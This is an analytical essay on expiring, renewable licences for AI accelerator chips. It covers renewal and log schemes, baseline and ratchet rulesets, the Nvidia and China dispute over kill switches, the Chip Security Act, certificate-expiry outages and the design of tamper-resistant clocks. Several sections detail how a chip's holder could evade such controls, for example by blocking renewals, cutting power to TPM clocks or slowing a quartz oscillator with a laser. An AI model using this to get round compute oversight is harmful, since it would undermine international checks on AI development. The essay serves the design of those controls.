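A public append-only log could show whether a restriction had been renewed, without relying on the approvers' word. The log's operators can add entries but can't remove or change old ones without leaving evidence, because each published state of the log includes a fingerprint of everything before it. The chip's firmware would accept a renewal only if it appeared in the log by a deadline, say 25 March. After that date, the operators would sign a dated statement of what the log contained for the period starting on 1 April. If the statement showed no renewal, the holder could present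 it to the chip to lift the restriction.

This prevents a chip's holder from escaping a restriction by blocking its renewal. A statement from February would be too old, and any honest statement from after the deadline would show the renewal. It also works if the approvers stop responding, because the operators can report an empty entry without their help. Since the same statement would work on every chip, the operators couldn't quietly withhold it from one company without withholding it from everybody, and a single leaked copy would lift the restriction on every chip.

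But the operators, instead of the approvers, can now withhold the proof. If there were only one operator, a government could keep the chips restricted by ordering it to stop publishing. If four of seven operators must sign, any four could prolong the restriction by not signing. They could also end it dishonestly, by signing a false statement or leaving a valid renewal out of the log.

The operators might also sign one version for the public and another for a favoured holder. Anyone who later compared the two could prove the fraud, but the chip can't compare them because it receives only what the holder gives it. By the time somebody noticed, the chip would be open. Choosing operators from rival countries would make collusion less likely, though many of those countries would probably be approvers too.

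A simpler remedy is to add a final date to the ruleset, after which the chip stops enforcing the restrictions, regardless of what the approvers or operators have done. This limits how long anyone can prolong a restriction by withholding a proof, and it works even if the whole authority has disappeared. However, the authority cannot extend the rule past that date on any chip whose holder objects.

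The final date could come late in a chip's useful life. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, that accelerators stop being useful for the most advanced development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a newer generation arrives. If the final date were four years after that arrival, the authority would give up fairly little, but the holder would also gain fairly little, since the chips would be unrestricted only when they were least valuable.

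The table compares these options when four of five approvers must sign a renewal. It assumes the chip can determine when the relevant date has passed, which is a separate problem.

| What the chip needs before it opens | How a holder could escape a valid renewal | Who could prolong the restriction without renewing it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the end date | Block the renewal message | Nobody |
| A release signed by four of five approvers | Persuade four approvers to sign a false release | Any two approvers who stay silent |
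| Refusals signed by two of five approvers | Persuade two approvers to sign both ways | Any four approvers who stay silent |
| A log statement signed by four of seven operators | Persuade four operators to sign a false statement | Any four operators who stay silent |
| Only a final date, years later | Wait | Nobody, once the final date has passed |

The separate refusals and the log both keep much of the benefit of lapse to open, but both still require someone to sign something at the right time. Only the first and last options free the chip without anyone's help, and under both, the holder can wait out a valid renewal.

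### A baseline instead of full freedom

A baseline ruleset avoids the blocked-renewal problem because it is stricter than the ordinary rules, so the holder wants the renewal to arrive. The chip therefore never needs proof that no renewal exists. If the approvers deadlock, the authority loses control over everything the baseline permits, and everything else stays blocked until they agree.

*International Security Applications* describes two political advantages of having a baseline to fall back on. If the baseline allows most uses other than AI research and development, a failed negotiation does much less harm, and the scheme may not need a separate way to extend old rulesets. States might also accept k-of-n approval without a veto, since they could fall back on the baseline if they disliked a new ruleset. But major states would probably refuse to be shut out of advanced AI development indefinitely.

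The safety of the baseline depends on the size of cluster it allows. Petrie and colleagues would permit any computation on clusters small enough that malicious actors could assemble similar ones from unrestricted chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a cluster of 1,000 chips would take about eight years to complete 10^26 operations, and one of 10,000 about nine and a half months. A baseline of 1,000 chips therefore looks safe if 10^26 is the right limit. If better training methods later gave the same result with a tenth of the computation, 1,000 chips would need only nine and a half months, and the authority couldn't lower the baseline in response.

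A holder might also divide a large project among many small clusters. Some AI models consist of several networks, each handling certain inputs, and Petrie and colleagues say that a chip cannot easily detect that the network it is training belongs to a larger system. They expect small components to limit the whole system's capability. To prevent the holder from linking several permitted clusters together, the guarantee processor would also have to check how many chips were in the cluster and how much data could leave it.

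If the baseline instead permits specific approved workloads, most chips that only answer users' requests might always run under it, and only developers would apply for licences. But nobody can withdraw an approval, even though a model's dangers may become clear long after its release. The rules must also specify who may approve a workload, because a state that could approve its own workloads could exempt itself from the international rules.

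Flaws in a baseline can't be patched without the holder's consent because the baseline is meant to guarantee the holder certain uses. If the authority could change it without consent, it could also shrink it, and the guarantee would be lost. The authority could seek consent by offering a repair together with a more generous ruleset. But if it could make the next ruleset conditional on accepting the repair, it could use the same pressure to make holders accept a smaller baseline. *International Security Applications* expects baselines to be too difficult for early flexHEG devices, though designers might add them later.

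### Rules that can only loosen

A ratchet requires each new ruleset to be at least as permissive as the last. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* cites an argument by the legal scholars Posner and Vermeule that sunset clauses and entrenching clauses are mirror images. An entrenching clause tries to stop later legislators from changing a law. A ratchet similarly entrenches the holder's permissions, while an end date acts as a sunset clause and removes the authority's restrictions.

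For a simple limit, the guarantee processor could enforce a ratchet by comparing two numbers. It would accept an update raising the limit from 10^26 operations to 10^27 and reject one lowering it from 10^27 to 10^26. More complicated rulesets are harder to compare. Voluntary updates have the same effect as a ratchet. Petrie and colleagues think voluntary updates are the best way to reassure owners who fear that a later update will make their chips report to an authority or reveal their location.

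A ratchet protects holders from new restrictions but does nothing to remove old ones. If the authority breaks down, the last rules it agreed stay in force, perhaps for the rest of the chip's life. This matters most where the first ruleset is very strict, as in the flexHEG proposal's example of a near-total ban on large workloads after a major accident. In that example, the restricted chips would first go into data centres that run approved models, and development would move onto them after a pause. If the approvers could then no longer agree, those chips would never be able to do anything except run approved models.

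Designers could write a schedule for loosening the limit into the first ruleset. It might set the limit at 10^25 operations until 2029 and 10^26 until 2031, then remove it. The chip would need a trustworthy clock but no messages, so neither a holder nor an authority could change the schedule by withholding a message. The approvers could agree to loosen the rules sooner, but they couldn't postpone a step that later evidence showed to be dangerous.

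*International Security Applications* suggests that development chips running newer firmware could refuse to send advanced models to any device that can't prove it has installed a suitable update. A company that depended on those models would then have a reason to load a renewal it would otherwise block. A state that trained its own models would have much less to lose by blocking the renewal.

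## The case against expiry dates in chips

Opponents of expiry disagree about what should replace it. Some would leave out the end date because they think a rule on AI chips is worth having only if it stays in force when a government changes its mind. Nvidia and the Chinese government object to any chip that an outsider could disable.

### Why a rule without an end date might be safer

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* makes the best argument for permanent rules, although it also proposes expiry dates. The paper argues that a major advantage of chip-enforced rules is that no state can suddenly abandon them. One state doesn't have enough signatures to rewrite the ruleset, so the rules bind everybody until the approvers agree on new ones. A state with its own chip factories could still leave by making accelerators without guarantee processors, but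 this would take time and give the others a chance to react. No country currently has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and the paper suggests that governments could deliberately keep it that way.

Permanent guarantees matter most to a country that is militarily strong but falling behind in AI. It may feel pressure to use its military advantage while it still has one. A lasting say over how other countries use AI would reduce that pressure. A say guaranteed for only 90 days would do much less, because the country might be further behind, and in a weaker bargaining position, at each renewal.

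An expiry date that lifts restrictions on chips could restart an AI race overnight. If a restriction ends on 1 April, every chip it covered becomes unrestricted that morning. Developers would know the date in advance and could have their data and code ready. Those with the largest clusters could then finish a previously forbidden training run within days, leaving little time for emergency diplomacy. The flexHEG paper raises the same concern about the collapse of an agreement based on attestation alone.

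A model of two rivals shows how a renewal date could end an agreement that would otherwise have lasted. Each side keeps to the agreement while its expected value of racing, W(1 − d)p, is below 1, where p is its chance of winning. In the model, joining the agreement is another round of the same game, in which the side that is ahead has a higher p. A renewal would repeat that round, so the side that is ahead could choose to race instead of renewing.

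Suppose the leading state is deciding whether to join when p is 0.6. With the authors' example values of W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.81, less than the 1 it gets from the agreement, so it joins. Two years later its lead has grown, p is 0.8, and racing is worth 1.08. Under a permanent rule, the state would like to leave but can't without breaking its own chips. If the rule needs the state's signature every 90 days, the state can leave by not signing. The authors suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions, which in this example must be worth slightly more than 0.08 to the leader. But the leader could ask for more at each renewal, about four times a year.

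This argument is much weaker against chips that lock at expiry. The flexHEG proposal calls for both persistent rules and three-month lifetimes, which are compatible because the chips stop working when their ruleset expires, rather than running without rules. A state that refuses to renew can't use those chips to race either. It gains only if it has other chips or has secretly broken the locks on the ones it holds.

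Permanent rules can also be dangerous. *International Security Applications* describes a state that discovers how to unlock large numbers of its chips quickly, then refuses to sign any change to the ruleset. Its rivals would remain bound by rules it had escaped. If the restriction instead expired unless renewed, leaving the chips unrestricted, those rivals could free themselves within 90 days by declining to renew it.

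### Nvidia and China on remote shutdown

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The Trump administration had lifted a restriction on H20 sales only weeks earlier, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed location tracking in Nvidia's chips and a way to "remotely shut down the technology". American researchers had been publicly proposing such functions for more than a year, but that isn't evidence that Nvidia had built them, and the company denied it.

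Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., repeated the denial in a company blog post in early August, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). The post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, also rejects proposals to add such controls in future. It notes that Nvidia's processors run medical scanners and air-traffic radar, and says a kill switch would be a single point of failure and a gift to hackers. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

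Much of this criticism is aimed at controls that work secretly or on a remote command. An expiring licence could instead have published terms, which the chip would apply using its own clock. The flexHEG proposal would also restrict enforcement to specialised AI chips, which excludes most of the equipment on Nvidia's list. However, a hospital that runs its software in a data centre could still lose service.

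The warning about a single point of failure is harder to answer. Anyone who stole the signing key could interfere with every chip, and if the authority failed to sign renewals, every chip would eventually stop. Splitting the key among several approvers helps protect against theft but can also make a failure to sign more likely, because a few missing signatures are enough to prevent a renewal.

Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object. CSIS expects embedded controls to push buyers towards suppliers that seem more neutral. It cites Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter partly for fear of American control through its software. It also expects the Chinese government to present even limited tracking as a reason to develop its own chips. This would weaken any locking scheme, because chips made outside it wouldn't have locks.

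Joint control would answer part of China's objection if China trusted the hardware. *International Security Applications* mentions long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Because of such suspicions, a government might not be satisfied with inspecting an American design. The paper advises against letting one bloc build the guarantee processors for another bloc's chips, because the builder could shut those chips down through a deliberate flaw in the licence check.

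One proposal would put two guarantee processors in each device, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then use a backdoor in its own processor without causing a mismatch. But a fault in either processor could lock a chip with a valid licence, so this protection against sabotage would raise the risk of accidental lockouts.

### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers have tried to avoid the argument over kill switches. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to catch chips that smugglers divert to China. According to CSIS, that version would require location verification within 180 days and a later study of stronger measures, such as slowing down a chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Congressional Budget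 Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Commerce Department would need ten more employees to administer it, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding the Act to the House's annual defence bill. The amendment would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for exported data-centre AI chips. The mechanism would have to show whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip. It could be regular on-site audits, a trusted company's confirmation that all the chips are accounted for, or a location check in which the chip responds to a server in a known place.

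The text also says that nothing in it directs the department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A licence that locks the chip at expiry hinders its functioning, so the Act would not require one. But the clause doesn't appear to ban such licences, since it limits only what the Act tells the department to do.

Two years after enactment, the department would begin yearly studies of stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and could then require some of these mechanisms. The studies would have to consider whether a mechanism created new security flaws. The requirements would never apply to chips inside the United States, so the Act would not give China the mutual restrictions that a joint renewal scheme is meant to provide.

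In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) complains that the deadlines are too long and that audits need only be "periodic". A holder that can predict the date of an audit can move incriminating hardware out of the building beforehand.

The chip industry opposed the bill at first. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said the representatives had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

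Nvidia changed its public position on tracking on 30 November. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), a program on each server collects data about the chips without changing anything and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would take effect. The company has accepted some compulsory tracking, but the announcement does not withdraw its objection to switching chips off.

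The Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The Senate's defence bill already contained it in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it in the final package. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the text had changed little. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

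### When certificates expire by accident

Nvidia's warning about a single point of failure can be compared with cases where expired certificates disabled large numbers of devices by mistake. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular organisation, and most have an end date. Certificates usually form a chain, in which a root certificate is used to verify an intermediate one, which is used to verify many products.

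Mozilla's Firefox browser accepts only add-ons with a valid signature. Mozilla failed to replace an intermediate certificate behind those signatures before it expired on 4 May 2019. Firefox rechecked add-ons about once a day, so over the following hours browsers around the world disabled ad blockers, password managers and nearly all other add-ons. The failure probably affected tens of millions of people. Mozilla sent out a first repair in about half a day, through a channel normally used for experiments, and released a corrected browser the next day. People who had turned off the experiments channel had to wait for the new release, and fixes for some older versions took several days longer.

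Google's second-generation Chromecast, a small device that plays video from a phone on a television, failed in a similar way on 9 March 2025. An intermediate certificate had expired after ten years, and phones began rejecting the devices as untrusted. This probably affected millions of devices. Google started distributing a fix about four days later. Owners who had reset their Chromecast to try to solve the problem had to wait longer, because a reset device couldn't complete its setup.

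In both cases, staff had overlooked an expiry date set years earlier. Many products relied on the same certificate, so they all failed together when it expired. A lockout of AI chips could be much more expensive. If an hour on one chip is worth $2, losing a million chips for four days would cost about $190 million in computing time alone.

Both repairs worked because the devices could still receive updates. A locked AI chip would need the same ability, so its guarantee processor must keep running and accepting signed messages after the accelerator stops. The key that verifies a repair also must not depend on the expired certificate, or the chip would reject the repair.

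The expiry of Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates involved far more machines but posed much less risk of a lockout. With Secure Boot, a PC's firmware checks the signature of the startup software before running it. Most Windows PCs sold since 2012 rely on certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011. Two of these expired in June 2026 and a third, which covers Windows' own startup software, in October. Microsoft began distributing replacements in 2024. It told owners that PCs without them would still start and receive ordinary Windows updates, but would miss future security fixes for the startup process.

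PCs can keep starting because their firmware generally doesn't enforce the dates. The open-source code on which many manufacturers base their firmware deliberately skips the time check when it verifies a signature. The firmware has no trustworthy clock at that stage, and a PC with a dead clock battery might otherwise fail to start. These machines therefore still accept an old signature after the certificate's end date. Some manufacturers' firmware may behave differently, but the June date alone would not stop a typical PC from working.

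A guarantee processor can't avoid lockouts in this way, because a ruleset's end date has no effect unless the chip enforces it. It could, though, ignore the end dates on the approvers' own certificates and enforce only those on rulesets and licences. This would prevent a failure like Firefox's. But a stolen signing key would then never expire, so the approvers would need another way to cancel it.

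### Allowing time for repairs

Designers could reduce the danger of accidental lockouts by letting chips keep working for a grace period after their licences expire. They could also stagger the end dates so that only a few licences expire on any one day, or let holders store the next licence in advance. But all of these measures would also delay the effect of a deliberate refusal to renew.

The delay is unavoidable because the chip can't distinguish an accident from a deliberate refusal. It receives no new licence whether an approver's signing equipment has failed or the approvers have decided to stop it. A chip that can keep running through 14 days of equipment failure will also run for at least 14 days after such a decision. The authority could send a message saying that the refusal was deliberate, but the holder would block it.

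The table shows the effects for 30-day licences, assuming that holders normally renew on the last day and that a fault stops the authority from signing for four days.

| Arrangement | Effect of the four-day fault | Longest time a chip can run after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| All licences end on the same date | Every chip stops if the fault begins on that date | 30 days |
| End dates spread evenly over 30 days | About 13% of chips stop | 30 days |
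| Same end date, with a 14-day grace period | No chip stops | 44 days |
| Same end date, with one more licence stored | No chip stops | 60 days |

Staggering expiry dates takes away the authority's chance to stop every chip quickly, a drawback the table doesn't seem to show. If all licences end on the same date, the authority can stop every chip within a day by refusing renewals the day before. With staggered dates, some chips will always have nearly 30 days left, so the authority would have to refuse renewals for a month before the last chip stopped.

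The extra time from a grace period could matter a lot. After a refusal, a 30-day licence leaves a cluster of 100,000 chips just enough time for one run of 10^26 operations, and a stored licence leaves enough for two. A dishonest holder could also hoard stored licences.

An authority could keep the 30-day maximum by issuing 16-day licences with a 14-day grace period. Each chip would then need about 23 licences a year instead of 12. The Firefox and Chromecast repairs suggest that 14 days would be enough to fix most simple mistakes, though a renewal authority made up of rival governments might take longer than a company to agree on a repair. Restricting the chip during the grace period, as Gomes suggests for missed reports, would also warn the operator, who might otherwise not notice the problem until the grace period had ended.

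If chips become unrestricted when their rules expire, an accidental lapse is harder to repair, because the owner has no reason to load a late renewal. A grace period would have to keep the restriction in force past its end date, so the owner would stay restricted because of the approvers' mistake. The owner could also still block the late renewal until the grace period ended.

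## Can a chip keep trustworthy time on its own?

A 30-day licence or a 14-day grace period has no effect unless the chip can measure how much time has passed. Cheap, ordinary parts can do this far more precisely than any of these schemes needs. It is much harder to keep the measurement going when somebody cuts the power, and to stop the chip's holder from interfering with it.

### How a chip measures time

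Almost every digital clock counts the vibrations of an oscillator, usually a small piece of quartz that vibrates at a steady rate when a circuit applies a voltage to it. The quartz crystals in wristwatches and most computer clocks vibrate 32,768 (2¹⁵) times a second, so a circuit that halves the rate 15 times produces one pulse per second. Processors run on faster oscillators, and a cycle counter records how many cycles have passed since the machine was last switched on.

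A cycle counter works like a stopwatch and contains no date. *SoK*, a survey of clock security (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025), explains that the operating system converts the count into seconds and adds them to a time it got from the network. After a power cut, the count starts over, and the counter doesn't show how long the power was off.

A battery-backed real-time clock fills this gap. It has its own oscillator and counter, which keep running while the rest of the machine is off. It typically draws about a millionth of an ampere, so an ordinary coin cell could in theory run it for about 25 years, although the cell would probably fail from age first. Somebody still has to set the date once. Intel's *Secure Time Guidelines* tell developers to do this either during installation or over an authenticated connection to a trusted server. The maker of a guarantee processor could do it at the factory.

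### Why accuracy is not the difficulty

A common watch crystal is accurate to about 20 parts per million, so it gains or loses up to 20 seconds in every million. Over a 90-day ruleset (7,776,000 seconds), the error is at most 156 seconds, or 2.6 minutes. A clock set at the factory could be wrong by up to about 42 minutes after four years.

Heat makes the error larger. A watch crystal runs fastest near 25 °C, and at other temperatures it slows by roughly 0.034 parts per million times the square of the difference in degrees. At 60 °C, which is plausible beside an accelerator that gives off as much as 1,200 watts, the crystal slows by another 42 parts per million, or about 5.4 minutes over 90 days. Temperature-compensated crystals drift less with temperature, and Nasrullah and Anwar list them as the usual choice in data centres.

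Even a clock that ran 1% slow, hundreds of times worse than a normal crystal, would give the holder less than one extra day in 90. Designers therefore need to make sure the guarantee processor detects when the clock stops, jumps or runs at a very wrong speed, but they don't need a better oscillator.

### The clock in a Trusted Platform Module

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip, found in most PCs and many servers, that stores keys and signs statements about the machine. Petrie and Aarne suggest that existing TPM designs could meet at least a minimal version of their requirements for a guarantee processor. Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, describes the chip's clock in detail in its *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019). It has since published newer editions, including one from March 2025 that its *TPM 2.0 Library* lists as a previous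 version.

The TPM keeps two values, Time and Clock. Time counts the milliseconds since its circuit last powered on, and returns to zero when the power fails. Clock advances along with Time, but the TPM regularly saves it to permanent memory and resumes from the saved value after a power cut. Software with the right authorisation can move Clock forward to make up for time spent switched off. The only way to move it back is to clear the TPM for a new owner, which resets it to zero. A ruleset that survived a change of owner would then start its lifetime again, so a guarantee processor would have to forbid this reset.

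Permanent memory wears out if a device writes to it too often, so the standard lets up to 70 minutes pass between saves. If the power fails just before a save, Clock can resume from a value more than an hour old and repeat values it had already counted. After an unexpected shutdown, the TPM keeps a "safe" flag off until the next save, when Clock is no longer repeating old values. Two counters, resetCount and restartCount, record how many times the TPM has restarted or resumed from sleep, so software can tell that Clock may have a gap.

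These features keep an expired key expired, but they don't guarantee that a key will ever expire. The Trusted Computing Group warns that an adversary holding the machine could "effectively stop the passage of time" for keys that have not yet expired, because each unexpected shutdown discards the time since the last save. This warning assumes that the adversary controls only the software and the power. The group's analysis leaves out physical attacks on the TPM itself.

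As a remedy, the group suggests combining a time limit with a limit on restarts, for example 20 minutes of use or two reboots. For a ruleset, designers might allow 90 days of operation or 100 restarts, whichever came first. Each restart can hide at most 70 minutes, so the holder could gain less than five days from all 100.

Another remedy is to add the full 70 minutes to the clock after every unexpected shutdown. TPMs do something similar with some of their counters, which jump to the highest value they could have reached. The TPM standard doesn't do this for Clock, because a clock that had jumped ahead could never return to the correct time. A renewal authority might accept that drawback on a chip that locks at expiry. An honest holder with ten power failures in a quarter would lose less than 12 hours.

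Both remedies cover only the time lost while the chip was running, not the time it spent switched off, which a TPM normally doesn't count. Suppose a holder loads a 90-day licence on 100,000 chips, uses them for 60 days and switches them off. A year later, after the approvers have banned training runs of 10^26 operations, the clock still shows 30 days left. That is enough for one such run, which takes about 29 days at the speed assumed earlier. A clock that stops when the power is off can limit how long the holder uses the chips, but it can't make a permission end on a particular date.

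The standard also allows Clock to run 15% slow, so a 90-day ruleset could last 106 days without anybody interfering. In the group's worst case, an attacker with authorisation also misuses the command for adjusting the speed and raises the error to 32.5%, which would make the ruleset last about 133 days. A guarantee processor built from a TPM design would need a much better clock than the standard requires.

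### Intel's trusted time and its withdrawal

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) came closer to what a locking chip needs. SGX lets a program run in an enclave, a protected area of memory that the operating system can't read or alter. But an enclave has no direct access to a clock, so it has to get the time from the operating system, and an attacker who controls the operating system can supply a false time.

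*Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel® Software Guard Extensions Platform Services* (Cen and Zhang, 2017), an Intel white paper, describes the company's solution. A separate security engine on the machine contained a battery-backed clock and sent its readings to enclaves over an encrypted channel. Intel meant the service for machines without a network connection, for example to enforce the expiry date on a rented film.

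The engine generated a new random number whenever its clock reset, for example when somebody replaced the battery. Each reading came with an "epoch" value computed partly from that number. An enclave enforcing a 90-day licence would store the reading and the epoch on the first day, then fetch both again at a later check. If the epoch was the same, the enclave could subtract the old reading from the new one to get the number of seconds that had passed. If the epoch was different, either the clock had reset or the service was now using a different engine, and the subtraction would give a meaningless result.

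The enclave could therefore detect that the clock had stopped, but not for how long. This is enough for a chip that locks when its licence expires, because the chip can treat any stoppage as an expiry, so the holder gains nothing by removing the battery.

The epoch does not protect against a slowed clock, because a crystal that runs at the wrong speed never triggers a reset. On ordinary PCs, the crystal for this clock is on the motherboard, outside Intel's chips, where the holder can reach it. The service also measured only elapsed time, so an enclave that needed the calendar date had to get it from a server.

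Intel later removed the service from all Linux machines, starting with version 2.9 of its SGX development kit, and its server hardware lacks the enclave that provided it. Most AI accelerators run in Linux servers, so the service is unavailable where a chip-licensing scheme would need it. Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)* reports that some cloud providers now use a remote time source instead. Neither notice gives a reason for the removal.

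### Processor counters and Arm's secure timers

Intel and AMD processors for PCs and servers have a timestamp counter, which programs can read very quickly and which rises at a constant rate on modern models. The counter restarts when the processor resets, the operating system can overwrite it, and software that runs virtual machines can give each one an altered value. It can measure short intervals on a machine whose administrator is honest, but it offers almost no protection against a holder who is also the administrator.

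Arm processors handle hostile software better. A feature called TrustZone divides the processor into a normal part, where the operating system runs, and a secure part for a small amount of trusted code. Arm's design includes a system counter that keeps running while the processor cores sleep, and timers that only the secure part can set or stop, even if the holder controls the operating system. But the counter resets after a complete loss of power, and TrustZone itself has no battery or calendar. It also doesn't stop somebody from changing the signal of the oscillator that drives the counter.

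### Licence keys with their own clocks

Software companies have had a smaller version of this problem for decades. Some sell programs with a dongle, a small device that the customer must plug into a computer to run the program. Thales, a French electronics company, makes one with a battery-backed clock inside. Thales calls its time-based licensing "tamper proof" on the product page *Sentinel HL Time*, but this is a marketing claim rather than a test result.

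Thales also offers a cheaper method that needs no separate clock. *How Sentinel LDK Protects Time-based Licenses With V-Clock* describes a "virtual clock" that stores the latest time it has recorded. When the licensing software restarts, it compares this record with the computer's own clock. If the computer's clock is more than 24 hours behind the record, the protected programs stop working until it catches up. The 24-hour allowance is for customers who travel between time zones. Thales acknowledges that this method gives less control than a real clock. The virtual clock can catch a customer who has set the date back to last month, but it cannot independently measure how long the computer was off.

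| Design | Counts while the main power is off? | What it can detect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM clock | Normally no | Restarts, and readings that may repeat old ones | Time spent switched off, large speed errors, physical attacks |
| Intel's trusted time for SGX | Yes, on a battery | A reset clock | A slowed crystal |
| Timestamp counter | No | Nothing reliable against the machine's administrator | Changes by the operating system |
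| Arm secure timers | No | Nothing about the time spent without power | Complete power loss, a slowed oscillator |
| Thales dongle with a clock | Yes, on a battery | A flat battery | Physical attacks, if the "tamper proof" claim is too strong |
| Thales virtual clock | No | A computer clock more than a day behind the last record | Time spent switched off |

### Attacks on a local clock

Nasrullah and Anwar classify attacks by how they affect a clock's readings. In "time travel" the clock jumps forwards or backwards, and in "time warping" it runs too fast or too slow. A third kind of attack makes readings less precise, which can ruin a financial exchange or a smart grid but hardly matters to a ruleset that lasts 90 days. They also find that research on secure clocks has mostly dealt with attacks over networks and has neglected the clock's physical parts. Expiring AI chips need the opposite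 priority, because the likely attacker owns the building they are in and has physical access to them.

For a designer, it is more helpful to sort the attacks by the part they affect.

| What the attack touches | What the holder gains on a chip that locks | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The clock stops, or loses recent time | A battery inside the enclosure, and treating any gap as an expired licence |
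| Oscillator | The clock runs slowly | An oscillator inside the enclosure, sensors, and a second oscillator of a different type |
| Stored time | The clock resumes from an earlier date | Protected memory inside the enclosure |
| Software that reads the clock | The guarantee processor receives a false or late reading | A direct connection between the clock and the guarantee processor |

The most physical attacks target the oscillator. Nasrullah and Anwar describe how laser light can considerably change the frequency of a quartz crystal without leaving any digital trace. Petrie and Aarne's tamper-responsive enclosure would already have sensors for lasers, temperature and sudden temperature changes, so it could also protect the crystal if the crystal were inside.

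Chip makers can add further protection by building a second oscillator from ordinary circuits on the silicon, without quartz. Such oscillators are much less accurate than quartz ones and are often off by about 1%, but the guarantee processor could compare the two and raise an alarm if they drifted further apart than that. The holder could then slow the quartz clock by only about 1% without setting off the alarm. Petrie and Aarne propose that three guarantee processors from different makers could settle disagreements by a two-thirds vote. The same could work for clocks, though clocks of the same type would help less because heat might slow all of them together.

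Protecting the stored time mostly means stopping the holder from restoring an old copy, a problem that clocks share with counters. An attacker can also tamper with the software that reads the clock, without touching the clock itself. To defend SGX enclaves against this, Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Aurora*, put the code that reads the hardware timers in protected firmware, which the operating system can't alter, and encrypted the readings on their way to the enclave. This gave a test database a trusted clock accurate to a microsecond. They assumed that nobody would attack the hardware, and accepted that the operating system could still shut the service off.

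That last weakness doesn't matter much for a chip that locks. If the guarantee processor treats a missing answer as an expired licence, the holder only hurts himself by blocking it. A late answer is more dangerous because, as Nasrullah and Anwar point out, a delayed reading is wrong even if nobody has altered it. A holder who could delay every reading by a week would get an extra week of use. A guarantee processor with its own clock in the same enclosure avoids this because no outside software handles the readings, but it is still vulnerable to mistakes in its own firmware.

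### One battery for the clock and the sensors

The battery that powers flexHEG's tamper sensors could also run the clock. This would probably add little to the load, because the sensors have to monitor the whole enclosure continuously.

Sharing the battery would also make it simpler to decide what should happen when the clock stops. If the shared battery fails, the sensors go off too, so somebody could have opened the enclosure in the meantime without being detected. The guarantee processor would have to respond as if somebody had, however it handled the date. Cutting the power to stop the clock would therefore trigger the same response as drilling through the enclosure wall.

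But that response might be to erase the device's keys or destroy the accelerator, which is a harsh penalty for a flat battery. If 1% of batteries failed each year, a data centre with 100,000 separately enclosed accelerators would lose 1,000 a year. Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare and the effect on reliability to be minimal, so the device would need to warn its operator long before the battery ran out.

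The battery could go inside or outside the enclosure. Staff could easily replace an outside battery, but the chip's holder could also disconnect it. An inside battery is harder to reach, but it must last for the life of the chip, including months in warehouses. Designers could combine the two, with a replaceable battery outside and a small reserve inside that keeps the clock running while someone swaps the outside one.

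Some enclosures need no battery. Petrie and Aarne describe walls whose exact electrical properties generate a secret key each time the device starts. Damaging the wall changes those properties, and the key is lost. They also think a tamper-evident case would probably not need a battery. Either choice would save money and maintenance but leave the clock without power whenever the chip is off. A team that chose its enclosure only for tamper protection might therefore give up fixed end dates without intending to.

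### What to do when the time is lost

Some chips will eventually lose track of the time through ordinary faults. Thales lets software companies choose what happens when a dongle's battery goes flat. By default, the dongle stops working for time-based licences. The company can instead let it switch to the weaker virtual clock, so that paying users aren't locked out, but this gives users who want the weaker clock a reason to run the battery down. The company has to decide early, because it can't turn this fallback off once the battery is flat.

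The right choice for an AI chip depends on what happens at expiry.

**Lapse to locked.** The chip should treat a lost clock as an expired ruleset or licence and stop. Otherwise, the holder could escape expiry by breaking the clock. To restart, the chip would generate a nonce (a number used only once) and accept only a renewal issued for that nonce, since without a clock it couldn't tell a new licence from an old one the holder had saved. Designers could let the chip run for perhaps three more days while the renewal arrived, but only once per licence. The main danger is again sabotage by a rival.

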